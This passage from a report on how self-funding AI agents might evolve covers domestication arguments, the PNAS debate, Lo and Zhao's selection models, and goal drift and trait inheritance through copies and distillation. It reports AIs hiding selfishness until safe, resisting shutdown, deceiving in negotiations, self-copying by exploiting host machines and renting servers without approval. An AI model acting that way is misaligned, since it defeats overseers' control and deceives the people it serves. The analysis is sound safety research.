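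In the efficient version of this economy, each machine builds one replacement for itself and people get the rest. Software with a higher $h$ makes more copies of itself and fewer goods. Prices can keep it from spreading if buyers know exactly what each machine's software will do. Machines that overproduce hardware then sell cheaply, firms use fewer of them, and they eventually disappear. Ely and Szentes prove that with perfect transparency the efficient economy is stable, meaning a few machines with slightly altered software cannot spread.

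If buyers in the model see only a noisy signal of a machine's output, every efficient outcome becomes unstable, however small the noise. The only stable outcome is one in which machines build only machines and people consume nothing.

The proof relies on very small changes. If $h$ is only slightly too high, the altered machine copies itself only slightly faster, but buyers are also much less likely to notice anything wrong. As the change gets smaller, the loss from lower demand shrinks faster than the copying advantage. As an invented example, suppose a change of size $d$ speeds up copying by $d$, and the machine loses $100d^2$ through lower demand. A change of 0.1 gains 0.1 and loses 1, so the altered machine dies out. A change of 0.001 gains 0.001 and loses only 0.0001, so it spreads. If better monitoring multiplies the loss by 100, the change of 0.001 fails too, but a change of 0.00001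 still succeeds.

The same reasoning applies to mission spending. An owner with imperfect accounts might notice a descendant that gives nothing to tenants, but not one that gives 19.9 percent of its surplus instead of the required 20. The smaller gift lets that descendant's lineage grow faster, but at a return of 10 percent a week, the lineage would need almost 50,000 weeks, or about 950 years, to go from 1 percent of the population to half. The theorem identifies which outcomes can last, but a population of agents could be very far from them. Larger changes would spread faster, but an owner would also find them more easily.

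Firms in the model choose which machines to use, so a low price reduces the share of bad ones. Ely and Szentes found this check too weak, and a self-funding agent that rents a server and starts its own child avoids it entirely, because the child needs no buyer. An owner can compare the child's prompt with the original word for word, but transparency in the model requires knowing what the agent will do with the prompt.

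### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but object that dog breeding does too. Many breeds are gentle and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding. So the conditions alone cannot show that AIs will become selfish. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a broad definition of natural selection that includes breeding, but his conclusions depend on a narrower one that excludes selection by intelligent agents.

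They borrow a test from biology, in which a population is domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Cats barely pass, because most of them choose their own mates. Language models pass easily, because their developers decide what to build. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Developers also try to remove models that show signs of deceit or power-seeking.

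A domesticated AI can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AIs to kill. Boudry and Friederich claim only that the outcome depends on what the breeders want. They also regard evolution as less Darwinian when developers borrow ideas from rival products or redesign a system from scratch, because borrowing mixes lines of descent and redesign makes large changes at once.

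Selfishness, as they define it, requires more than seeking revenue. An AI that understands its own situation is selfish if one of its unconditional goals is to keep existing, and perhaps to reproduce, whatever its designers want. An Automaton that looks for any path to revenue when its balance is low does not meet this definition on that evidence, because its designers programmed that response. The arithmetic agents whose accuracy collapsed when Pilgrim and colleagues charged for tokens do not meet it either.

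An agent that understood how people were choosing among AIs might hide its selfishness and behave well until it was safe to stop. Boudry and Friederich reply that such an agent must already be selfish, so the scenario cannot explain how selection made it so. They also know of no compelling reason to expect each generation to become slightly more selfish without the designers reacting, as a gradual version would require. The first reply holds for selection, but a selfish goal could arise in another way, such as training, and breeders who judge by conduct would then fail to remove it. On the second, Ely and Szentes describe how changes too small to detect could accumulate, though in their model the pressure against those changes comes from prices, not from a designer looking for them.

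Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that escape human control could evolve to seek dominance and resist being switched off. Such AIs would have "gone feral," copying themselves without supervision and competing over many generations for resources such as computing time and money. Even then, intelligent AIs might plan their own development by explicit criteria, in which case selection would not be blind.

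### The exchange in PNAS

In April 2026 two biologists and an AI researcher, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, took the dispute to PNAS with *Evolvable AI*. The paper distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. This is close to Boudry and Friederich's distinction between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and his co-authors trust the breeders less.

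They argue that farmers bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect the farmers' control, such as the taste of milk or the size of corn, whereas AI companies select for cognitive capacity, which could help a system escape control. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that escaping control doesn't require great intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals without any. It also warns that imperfect control favors whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favor resistant bacteria.

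Boudry answered in a long essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, and later condensed it into a letter to the journal. He notes that people have selected chess computers for cognitive capacity for decades without making them any harder to control. The comparison is weak for an agent with a wallet, such as an Automaton, which can rent servers and edit its own code. A chess program can only choose moves, so it has no opportunity to evade control however well it plays.

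Müller and colleagues also object that nobody is in overall charge. Users, hobbyists and competitors can all copy and modify open models, and in a passage Boudry quotes, they write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that thousands of unconnected breeders also shaped medieval crops and dogs. He thinks such varied preferences make it less likely that AIs will all converge on one selfish type.

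That is a good reply about open models, but self-funding agents face the same pressure to earn revenue whatever their owners prefer. A tenants' charity, a poetry magazine and a trading firm may want quite different things from their agents, yet each agent stops if it cannot pay for its computing, unless its owner is willing to cover the bill.

The two sides also disagree about later stages of selection. A company may select its models for docility, but platforms that use them may select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry says that humans are still breeding those systems for traits that humans want, so the harm comes from motives such as profit. If every owner of a legal-help agent copied the most profitable prompt, he could give the same explanation, but the tenants would still lose their help. Whether humans direct the selection matters mainly because, if they do, somebody made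 each choice and could have chosen differently.

Boudry argues that language models produce deceptive text because they continue the kind of story they are given. He adds that deceiving people lowers a model's fitness, because companies retrain models that do it. Andon Labs' shop simulations suggest that retraining works unevenly, since deceptive negotiation returned in Claude Fable 5 soon after Opus 4.8, which had behaved better.

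In their July *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that even careful breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex AIs by their outward behavior and could miss rare but catastrophic failures. They say deception could give AIs leverage over people and help them gain new abilities, including replication with heritable variation. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in their host machines, but concede that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution". Because some experts think society could collapse, they want regulators to prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

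Boudry found this unconvincing. In a further essay, *What Does AI Want?*, he points out that breeders judged dogs by their outward traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. He also objects that precaution can itself do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the burning of fossil fuels. But both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild.

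Boudry's most important argument is about what it takes to have a goal. An evolved creature has drives that persist across situations, including a deep impulse to preserve itself, while a program has a narrow target that depends on its context. Natural selection gives deception a purpose by rewarding it. A moth whose wing markings fool predators leaves more offspring, so the genes for those markings spread. Boudry argues that deception has no such purpose for a deployed language model, because whether the model propagates does not depend on whether it deceives anybody.

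### How far the dispute applies to self-funding agents

Self-funding supplies the feedback that Boudry finds missing. If a misleading sales pitch brings in more money, the agent that uses it can run longer and pay for more copies of its prompt. The prompt then spreads, like the moth's genes, because the deception works. Boudry's argument is therefore much more reassuring about a chatbot whose company decides what to build next than about a lineage of agents funded by their own sales.

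Such a lineage passes on mostly text, since an Automaton does not ordinarily retrain its model. The model's weights remain domesticated in Boudry and Friederich's sense, even while the agent's prompt and memory compete in an open market. A company could replace the model that every agent runs on at once, and the new model might respond very differently to the same prompts. Müller and colleagues' warning about breeding for cognitive capacity applies mainly to the companies that train models, while their ecosystem scenario better fits the prompts and memories.

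In another PNAS letter, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) list five properties to check, at a minimum, when assessing whether a system could evolve. The table applies them to Automaton's published design and to an ordinary model that a company trains and sells.

| Property | Automaton | Company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | An agent can rent a server and start a child | The company decides which models to build and release |
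| Heredity | The child starts with a prompt its parent wrote | Engineers reuse data and methods |
| Variation | Agents edit their own code and write new prompts | Engineers change the design and training |
| Selection | An agent stops at a zero balance | Sales, tests and regulation influence the company |
| Access to the outside world | Wallet, software tools and rented servers | Whatever tools the customer connects |

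As described, Automaton has all five properties. An agent that rented a server for its child agent without approval would also breach two of Rana and Singh's proposed limits, which bar agents from acquiring cloud computing autonomously and from deploying themselves without supervision.

In practice, selection by earnings is the weakest of the five, because owners have funded most of the agents with published accounts. Those owners chose which agents survived, so they acted as breeders. Spore.fun's agents raised their own money, but its developers set the rules for reproduction and chose among candidate launches. By Boudry and Friederich's test, an agent would become feral only if it could start its own copies without human supervision, and those copies would have to earn enough to cover their running costs to survive.

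If some agents did reach that point, selection would favour earning as a goal over earning as a mere habit only if the market kept changing, because both produce the same sales until demand for the old service disappears. A population that had survived several such changes would probably contain more agents that pursue income.

But an agent devoted to tenants would also look for something new to sell, because it needs income to keep operating. Changing markets favour agents that pursue money flexibly, whether for its own sake or to support a mission. Selection can favour money as the final goal only if agents earn more than their costs and differ in what they do with the surplus.

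## Which route acts faster

A self-funding agent may learn to put revenue first, or more profitable agents may replace it before it has learned anything. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, an unrefereed draft dated 20 November, Lo and Zhao (2026) use a mathematical model to work out which is likely to happen sooner. In the model, the environment changes and only a few agents already suit the new conditions. Lo and Zhao compare three ways the population can adapt.

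Under Darwinian evolution, market selection acts alone, so the unsuited agents never change and the suited ones gradually replace them. Under Lamarckian evolution, the unsuited agents also learn, and their copies inherit what they learned. The name comes from the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Software can do this easily because a parent only has to copy its memory folder to its child. Under agent-directed evolution, the agents also try altered versions of themselves and keep the best one. Selection operates in all three cases.

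As Lo and Zhao recount, Farmer and Belin predicted in 1991 that artificial organisms would evolve much faster than living ones because they could pass on what they had learned and design their own improvements. The new model quantifies that prediction.

### The cost of suiting the old market

Lo and Zhao leave their agents' actions abstract. Treating one action as taking a paid job and the other as taking a free job is this report's interpretation of their mathematics.

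In each generation, every agent takes a paid job with probability $f$ and a free job with probability $1-f$. All agents then face the same market. With probability $p$, clients have money, so each agent that took a paid job leaves $m$ descendants and those that took free jobs leave none. With probability $1-p$, a donor rewards free work instead, and only the agents that took free jobs leave descendants.

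Brennan and colleagues, who use the same framework, show that a lineage can do better when some of its agents take the job that succeeds less often. Suppose paid work succeeds in 80 percent of generations and free work in the other 20 percent. An agent that always takes paid work succeeds 80 percent of the time, while one that takes it at random 80 percent of the time succeeds only 68 percent of the time. But a lineage whose agents all take paid work dies out in the first generation that rewards free work. A lineage that divides its agents between the two kinds of work survives either way, and it grows fastest in the long run when 80 percent of them take paid work.

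The lineage's expected logarithmic growth per generation is

$$I_p(f) = \log m + p\log f + (1-p)\log(1-f)$$

with natural logarithms, and it is highest when $f = p$. Growth regret is the amount by which a lineage falls short of that maximum:

$$\mathcal{R}_p(f) = p\log\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Suppose paid work used to succeed 40 percent of the time and now succeeds 60 percent. A lineage that still takes paid jobs with probability 0.40 has a growth regret of $0.6\log 1.5 + 0.4\log\tfrac{2}{3}$, or about 0.081. In a typical generation, it ends up about 8 percent smaller than it would have with the best mix.

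Near the best mix, regret is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from it. A population that has closed nine tenths of the gap takes paid jobs with a probability of about 0.58 and has about 1 percent of its original regret left. Lo and Zhao use that 1 percent as their main target for comparing speeds.

### The three mechanisms in one example

Their example uses the same change from 0.40 to 0.60. One agent in 10,000 already takes paid jobs with probability 0.60, and the others start at 0.40.

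Selection changes only the shares of the two lineages. When paid work succeeds, the odds of the suited lineage rise by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. When free work succeeds, they fall to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of their previous value. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by 0.081 a generation. This is the suited lineage's growth advantage, which Lo and Zhao write as $\Delta$, and it equals the unsuited lineage's growth regret.

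Learning changes the unsuited agents themselves. If $f_t$ is their probability of taking a paid job in generation $t$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ is the new best probability, then

$$f_{t+1} = f_t + \lambda\,(p_{\text{new}} - f_t)$$

The parameter $\lambda$ is the fraction of the remaining gap that learning closes in each generation. It depends on how much an agent learns and how faithfully its descendants inherit the change. With $\lambda = 0.10$, the probability rises from 0.40 to 0.42 in the first generation and to 0.438 in the second.

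In each generation, the agent searches before it learns. It makes $n$ variants of itself, and each variant closes a fraction of the gap to the best mix, drawn uniformly between zero and $\rho$. A small $\rho$ means a hard problem, where even a lucky attempt makes little progress. An evaluator picks the variant closest to the best mix, and that variant then learns as before. With one variant and $\rho = 0.5$, search closes a quarter of the gap on average and learning closes a tenth of what remains, so a typical first step goes from 0.40 to 0.465.

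Lo and Zhao derive the long-run rate at which the logarithm of regret falls under each mechanism. They also simulate the example 200,000 times to find the average number of generations it takes.

| Mechanism | Long-run rate | Rate in the example | Generations to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | $2\Delta$ | 0.162 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | $-2\log(1-\lambda)$ | 0.211 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | $-2\log(1-\lambda) + 2G_n(\rho)$ | 0.824 | 6.2 |

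A rate of 0.211 means that regret falls by about 19 percent a generation. The twos appear because regret depends on the square of the gap. The contribution of search, $G_n(\rho)$, is the average of $-\log(1-\rho U^*)$, where $U^*$ is the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. For one variant and $\rho = 0.5$, $G_n(\rho)$ is 0.307.

Lamarckian evolution has a higher long-run rate than Darwinian evolution only if

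$$\lambda > 1 - e^{-\Delta}$$

In the long run, learning multiplies the gap by $1-\lambda$ each generation, while selection multiplies the unsuited lineage's share by about $e^{-\Delta}$, so the process with the smaller factor is faster. In the example, learning must close more than 7.8 percent of the gap per generation to be faster, so 10 percent is just enough. Lo and Zhao prove that when the condition holds, agent-directed evolution is the fastest of the three and Darwinian evolution the slowest, both in long-run rate and in the expected time to reach any sufficiently strict target.

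Each extra variant helps less than the one before. Trying ten variants instead of one reduces the time from 6.2 generations to 3.9, but one search can close at most half the gap, however many variants it tries. Variants also cost money, which matters to an agent that pays its own bills. If each variant costs 5 percent as much as a round of learning, the cheapest choice in the long run is five variants when $\rho$ is 0.5 and no search when $\rho$ is 0.005.

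### The delay caused by rarity

In this example, learning is only 30 percent faster than selection in the long run, but it reaches the target in less than a sixth of the time. Most of the difference arises because suited agents are rare at first. While they are one in 10,000, even rapid growth in their numbers hardly changes the population's average behavior. Lo and Zhao call the resulting delay the seed penalty.

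The paper discloses that AI models were used to check the formal model and derive several results, but its two main figures are easy to reproduce by hand. To cut regret to 1 percent by selection alone, the suited lineage must grow from one agent in 10,000 to about 90 percent of the population. At a factor of 1.5 each time, paid work must succeed in 29 more generations than free work does. Paid work succeeds in six generations out of ten and free work in four, a net gain of two in every ten, so this takes 145 generations on average. Learning only has to shrink the gap to a tenth of its size, which takes 22 steps at a factor of 0.9 each, since $0.9^{22}$ is just under 0.1.

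The same calculation gives the average wait for other starting shares.

| Share of suited agents at the start | Generations by selection alone | Generations by learning alone, $\lambda = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200 | 22 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 145 | 22 |
| 1% | 85 | 22 |
| 10% | 60 | 22 |
| 50% | 40 | 22 |

When suited agents are rare, each tenfold fall in their starting share adds about 28 generations to the time selection takes. If there are none, selection never starts, whereas learning still takes 22 generations.

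The wait for selection is also much less predictable. With a starting share of one in 10,000, the standard deviation of the wait is about 59 generations, because an early run of free-work generations can set the suited lineage back a long way. An owner could see almost no change in a population over 100 generations and wrongly conclude that the market was not selecting for paid work.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), a companion draft, proves a general lower limit on the delay. If a better-adapted type starts at a fraction $z_0$ of its rival's size, it takes on average at least $\log(1/z_0)$ divided by its growth advantage to catch up. For the one suited agent in 10,000, this lower limit is 114 generations.

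The companion draft also simulates removing the penalties that have kept most AI systems in a population helpful to humans. In three versions with different settings, the typical time to come close to the new best mix ranged from 600 to 2,200 generations. In one version, the best share of helpful actions was only 0.20, but the average share over the first 50 generations was at least 0.87. If a similar population of self-funding agents lost its outside support, selection alone might leave most of its mission work in place for a long time.

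### From generations to calendar time

A generation of agents could last minutes or months. Market selection can act no faster than agents go bankrupt and raise money for copies, and these steps are slow in the published designs.

The best-documented timings come from EternalSeedBox, the fleet of self-copying servers in *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*. Each server decides every 12 hours whether to renew its lease or start a child, but it buys its lease 30 days at a time, so a server that runs out of income keeps operating until the paid period ends. Copying takes at most two hours, because a server abandons any attempt that runs longer. Saving for a child takes much longer, because by default the parent must still have 90 days of running costs left after paying for it. In a 510-day simulation with income, the fleet had 268 births and 190 deaths, and the median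 lifespan was 60 days. In a second simulation, which gave the first server €10,000 and no income, the median lifespan was 90 days and the first death came on day 49.

Spore.fun gave its agents a shorter deadline for reproducing, such as 14 days.

Learning can happen far more often than market selection. The Automaton-like agent in the user's 14-day log described earlier completed a goal about every 73 minutes. An agent working at that pace could update its memory about 20 times a day if it wrote one useful note after each goal. Conway Research says that rate limits prevent "runaway self-modification" in Automaton, so an agent may edit its code less often than it writes notes. How often owners of self-funding agents retrain their models is undocumented, so the monthly interval in the next table is an assumption.

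The table applies the figures 145, 22 and 6.2 to these intervals. For learning, each update counts as one of Lo and Zhao's generations, with the same 10 percent step.

| Process | Interval | Basis for the interval | Time to cut regret to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 1 day | Assumption | 145 days |
| Selection | 14 days | Spore.fun's rule | 5.6 years |
| Selection | 30 days | EternalSeedBox's leases | 12 years |
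| Selection | 60 days | Median EternalSeedBox lifespan, simulated | 24 years |
| Notes in memory | 73 minutes | Goals in the user's log; one useful note per goal is an assumption | 27 hours |
| Revised instructions | 1 week | Assumption | 5 months |
| Retraining | 30 days | Assumption | 22 months |
| Retraining with search, one variant | 30 days | Assumption | 6 months |

The times for the two routes overlap in the table, so either can be faster. Selection with daily removal would reach the target in 145 days, while learning through monthly retraining without search would take 22 months. Learning from frequent notes is faster than every version of selection in the table, but only if the notes contain useful lessons. The agent in the user's log never had a paying customer, so it could not have learned which work pays from any of its 276 goals.

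EternalSeedBox also provides a rough check on the size of the growth advantage. Its servers inherit a trait called caution, which sets how much money they keep in reserve when they reproduce. While income was available, low-caution servers each had 0.0294 children a day and high-caution servers 0.0198. If both groups died at the same rate, the low-caution servers would have a growth advantage of 0.0096 a day, or about 0.58 over a 60-day lifespan. That is seven times the $\Delta$ in Lo and Zhao's example. At this rate, a lineage could grow from one in 10,000 to 90 percent in about 3.3 years of continuous income, compared with 24 years in the table.

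That estimate favors selection. The simulation set payments at about ten times the servers' rent, mainly because roughly half of all payments failed to arrive. Low caution still did not take over. By day 450, servers in the lowest range of caution made up about 40 percent of the fleet, and those in the highest range about 43 percent. Income stopped whenever the fleet reached 60 servers, and each child's caution moved a fifth of the way back towards 0.5, which partly erased any advantage its parent had gained from an unusual level of caution.

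Owners can change a fleet's behavior faster than learning or selection can. Every EternalSeedBox server checks for new code once a minute and installs whatever it finds, so the developer can change the whole fleet's behavior almost at once. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this is the limiting case $\lambda = 1$, in which the population reaches its target in a single step. An investigator who sees a whole population turn to paid work overnight should look for a code update before suspecting learning or selection.

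### When selection gets there first

Lo and Zhao's agents learn once per generation, but real agents may update their memory many times between one round of bankruptcies and the next. The condition for learning to win in the long run then has to compare speeds per day. If updates are $t_L$ days apart and a generation lasts $t_S$ days, it becomes

$$\frac{-\log(1-\lambda)}{t_L} > \frac{\Delta}{t_S}$$

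With the server fleet's growth advantage of 0.58, a 60-day generation and 20 notes a day, learning acts faster than selection if each note closes more than about 0.05 percent of the gap. An agent with a working memory and regular sales should easily exceed that. Selection acts faster when the left side is very small or the right side is large.

The left side is zero if the agents cannot keep what they learn. A model with fixed weights and no memory, like those in the arithmetic market described earlier, makes the same choices after a thousand jobs as after one. If an agent's owner wipes its memory every night, its learning starts again each day from the original instructions.

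Lamarckian evolution, which combines learning with selection, can also be slower than selection alone if learning is slow. When Lo and Zhao reduced $\lambda$ from 0.10 to 0.01 in their example, the average time under Lamarckian evolution rose from 22 generations to 223, compared with 145 for selection alone. This can happen because learning shrinks the differences between lineages on which selection depends.

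Learning can still be the faster route when it fails the long-run condition. If it closes 5 percent of the gap per generation, less than the 7.8 percent required, it still reaches the 1 percent target in 46 generations. When only one in 10,000 agents is suited, learning alone is faster as long as it closes more than about 1.6 percent of the gap per generation. The condition describes only what happens after the seed penalty is over, but an owner will usually care about the whole period.

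This is also why a large initial share helps selection. If half the agents already suit the new market, selection takes 40 generations, fewer than the 46 that learning takes at 5 percent. Self-funding agents could easily start this way, because many owners copy the same published prompts. If half the owners use a prompt that favors paid work, that lineage does not have to grow from a single agent.

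Selection acts faster when differences in profit are larger. Suppose the chance of paid work succeeding jumps from 10 to 90 percent. Agents suited to the new market then have a growth advantage of 1.76, and learning would have to close 83 percent of the gap per generation to keep up with selection in the long run. Even if only one agent in 10,000 suits the new market, selection takes an average of 7.5 generations to cut regret to 1 percent. Learning that closes 10 percent of the gap per generation takes 24, so most of the unsuited agents are gone before they can adjust.

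The sooner loss-making agents go bankrupt, the faster selection acts in calendar time. Qu and colleagues describe a design in which each agent keeps its own balance but pays part of any surplus above a set level into a shared wallet. If loss-making agents can draw on that wallet, they survive longer and selection acts more slowly. Owners who top up their agents by hand have the same effect, so bankruptcy probably removes agents more slowly today than the agents' designs suggest.

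### How far the assumptions hold

The model assumes an easy form of learning, in which agents always move towards the new best mix without needing to know what it is. Lo and Zhao justify this by comparing it with training, which moves a system towards whatever its objective rewards. Their draft also considers learning aimed at a different target, in which case faster learning brings agents to the wrong mix sooner.

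An agent that had to learn the best mix from results alone would find it harder. Suppose it uses the finite-memory rule from Brennan and colleagues' model and, after each generation, moves a tenth of the way towards whichever kind of work succeeded. Its probability of taking a paid job may reach 0.60 early on, but recent results keep pushing it up and down, so it ends up varying around 0.60 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Its average regret stays at about a third of the original level. An agent that gave equal weight to every result would eventually settle, but it would need roughly 600 generations to reduce its average regret to 1 percent.

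Those figures assume one informative result per generation. An agent that completes 20 jobs a day gets more evidence, unless the jobs all succeed or fail for the same reason. A language model can also read a price list and conclude that contract reviews pay better than eviction cases without trying either. So $\lambda$ could be close to 1 when the profitable choice is obvious and close to 0 when it depends on probabilities that an agent can learn only from experience.

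The model also gives selection an advantage, because the suited agents start at exactly 0.60 and pass that mix on without error. If they are missing, the model has no mutation that could produce them, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge. In practice, copying often alters an agent, as it did in the arithmetic market. Such changes could produce a suited agent, but they could also spoil a good prompt, as the pull towards average caution did in the server fleet.

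The evaluator in the agent-directed version always identifies the variant closest to the best mix, which a self-funding agent is unlikely to manage. A real agent would have to judge each variant by its sales over a short trial, and luck would sometimes make a worse variant look better. The figure of 6.2 generations is therefore the most optimistic of the three.

Another assumption is that an agent that picks the wrong job leaves no descendants, which affects both how fast the population changes and where it ends up. Under this assumption, a lineage needs to keep some of its agents in free work. Most real agents, however, have reserves and can survive one bad generation. Brennan and colleagues note that the best division can change when outcomes are less extreme. Suppose that agents with the right job leave 1.2 descendants each, those with the wrong job leave 0.8, and paid work succeeds 60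 percent of the time. The lineage whose agents always take paid jobs then grows fastest. Milder losses can make selection for revenue more complete, because the lineage no longer needs free work as insurance.

Lo and Zhao did not estimate any of their parameters from deployed agents. The starting share of one in 10,000 and the learning fraction of 10 percent are illustrative choices, and changing either can change the result severalfold. In the companion draft, they describe their parameter ranges as illustrative because the quantities are difficult to measure. Data from real markets cannot yet replace these choices. Spore.fun's 13 births, for example, are far too few to reveal a growth advantage as small as 0.081 per generation.

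## What happens when profitable agents are copied, forked or fine-tuned

What an agent has learned is lost when it stops running, unless a successor receives it. Copying a changed agent can pass on what it learned, which gives market selection a new trait to act on. Suppose ten legal-help agents start at 30 free cases a week and break even, and one of them learns to take 10 free cases and 90 paid ones. It clears $100 a week, enough to pay for a $1,000 copy every ten weeks. If each copy receives the parent's memory and rewritten instructions, it also takes 10 free cases, and the lineage doubles every ten weeks. After 40 weeks, the lineage makes up 16 of the 25 agents, and the average agent takes 17.2 free cases a week.

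If each copy receives only the charity's original instructions and learns nothing, it takes 30 free cases and never earns enough to copy itself. After 40 weeks there are 14 agents, and they still take an average of 28.6 free cases. An investigator who applied the Price equation every ten weeks would attribute most of the decline in free cases in the first population to selection, although the decline began with one agent's learning.

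A fork is a copy that runs on its own after somebody alters its instructions, tools or memory. Forking can remove or preserve a learned habit. If an owner restores the charity's mission statement in a fork but keeps the parent's memory folder, the fork may keep the preference for paying clients.

### What a successor can inherit

| What the successor receives | What it inherits from the parent's experience | What the inheritance depends on |
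|---|---|---|
| The original prompt | Nothing | – |
| A prompt the parent rewrote | Rules the parent put into words | How the successor's model interprets them |
| The parent's memory or record of actions | Past cases and the habits visible in them | How strongly the model continues patterns in its context |
| The parent's weights | Everything that training changed | Whether the owner has access to the weights |
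| Training data the parent wrote | Conduct the examples show, and sometimes traits they don't mention | The base model, the training method and the prompt |

A prompt alone can pass on much of an agent's behavior. The arithmetic agents that Pilgrim and colleagues studied inherited nothing else, yet their accuracy collapsed when the market charged for the tokens they wrote. Reading tokens was free, so a long inherited prompt cost nothing. An agent on a commercial model usually pays for both, which gives an advantage to lineages with short prompts and small memories.

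An agent may also pass on only part of its improvement. In Lo and Zhao's model, an agent that closes 20 percent of the gap to the best mix of work and passes on half of that improvement has a learning fraction, $\lambda$, of 0.10. An agent that closes 10 percent of the gap and passes on all of the improvement has the same $\lambda$.

### Taking over another agent's record

Menon and colleagues tested whether a model that resists pressure on its own will adopt bad habits from another model's record. They used a run in which GPT-4o mini had managed the simulated investment fund for 30 quarters. It had been told to maximize profit, but messages urging lower emissions had gradually drawn it away from that goal. Newer models then took over from its record for ten quarters, under the same instructions and pressure.

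When they started from scratch, the newer models kept to the goal of profit almost perfectly. After reading GPT-4o mini's record, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted from that goal as it had, and generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to pursuing profit.

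The researchers also had GPT-4o mini cut emissions as a temporary step towards profit and continue for ten quarters after it should have switched back. Newer models then took over. GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini consistently eliminated the drift within ten quarters when the temporary phase had lasted 16 quarters, but only GPT-5.1 did so when it had lasted 32. The other models generally invested new money correctly but failed to sell the old environmental stocks. So a successor can inherit commitments as well as habits. For example, a new legal-help agent might accept tenants but still have to fulfill its predecessor's business contracts.

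The agents in these tests drifted away from profit, so the tests provide no evidence that revenue-seeking is passed on more easily than devotion to a mission. The 30-quarter test also used a single record from GPT-4o mini. When Menon and colleagues tried the idea again in a simulated emergency room, the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting.

A test of whether models obey their main instructions would not have identified the vulnerable ones. The researchers gave each model one goal in its main instructions and a contradictory goal in a user's message. Qwen3-235B followed its main instructions more often than any model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini, yet it also adopted the inherited drift.

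An Automaton could also inherit habits without making a copy. When its balance recovers and it switches from a cheaper model back to a leading one, the leading model receives a history that includes the cheaper model's choices. If that history shows weeks of turning tenants away, the leading model might keep turning them away after the shortage has ended.

### Families of fine-tuned models

Public model repositories show what happens when many people copy and fine-tune the same models. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. Many entries name the model their developers started from, so the researchers could reconstruct family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 descendants across several generations. Eighteen came directly from the original, but only two of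 those had descendants of their own.

Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata, such as license, language and intended task. Models in the same family resembled each other more than randomly chosen models did. However, two models fine-tuned from the same parent were more alike, on average, than a parent and its child.

Random copying errors would instead make siblings less similar to each other than to their parent. If each child changed a different tenth of its parent's traits, it would match its parent on 90 percent of them, while two siblings would match each other on only about 80 percent. Siblings can be closer to each other than to their parent only if they tend to change in the same way. This kind of change belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation, so a whole family's traits can shift in one direction even if every member has the same number of descendants.

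The changes did have consistent directions. Licenses tended to become more permissive, models tended to go from supporting many languages to supporting only English, and documentation tended to become shorter and more standardized. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the shift to English reflects demand for English-language products. If so, developers were adapting their models to a market, much as the owner of a profitable agent might fine-tune each copy for paying clients.

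But metadata doesn't show how a model behaves. A developer who fills in fewer language fields may have changed only the model's description. The study therefore suggests directed change in model families, but it can't show whether their behavior became more commercial.

If records of which model descends from which are missing, investigators could try to infer them from the models themselves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) does this for repeatedly fine-tuned models, but it assumes that no model in the family tree is missing. That assumption would often fail under market selection, because a bankrupt agent's weights may be lost along with its rented server.

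### Training data written by a parent

An owner can also train a successor on examples the parent wrote. This is called distillation, and it teaches one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. If the examples show a legal-help agent turning tenants away, the student may learn to do the same. The owner could delete those examples before training, but that may not be enough. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student can acquire a trait from data with no apparent connection to it, an effect called subliminal learning.

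In the standard experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model to love a particular animal and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove any output that contains more than the requested numbers, then fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the rest. The student often names the teacher's favorite animal as its own. A student trained on numbers from a teacher without that instruction does not show the same increase in naming that animal.

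van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in Qwen and Gemma models. It was strongest for politicians. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. But Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after learning from teachers that loved those animals, and a Ministral model showed almost no effect at all.

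Inspecting the data would not have revealed the trait. The researchers trained a statistical classifier to separate a teacher's sequences from the control's, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Van der Weijden and colleagues also found the effect, usually in a weaker form, with chess moves instead of numbers, and *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports it in all eight new fine-tuning tasks it tested.

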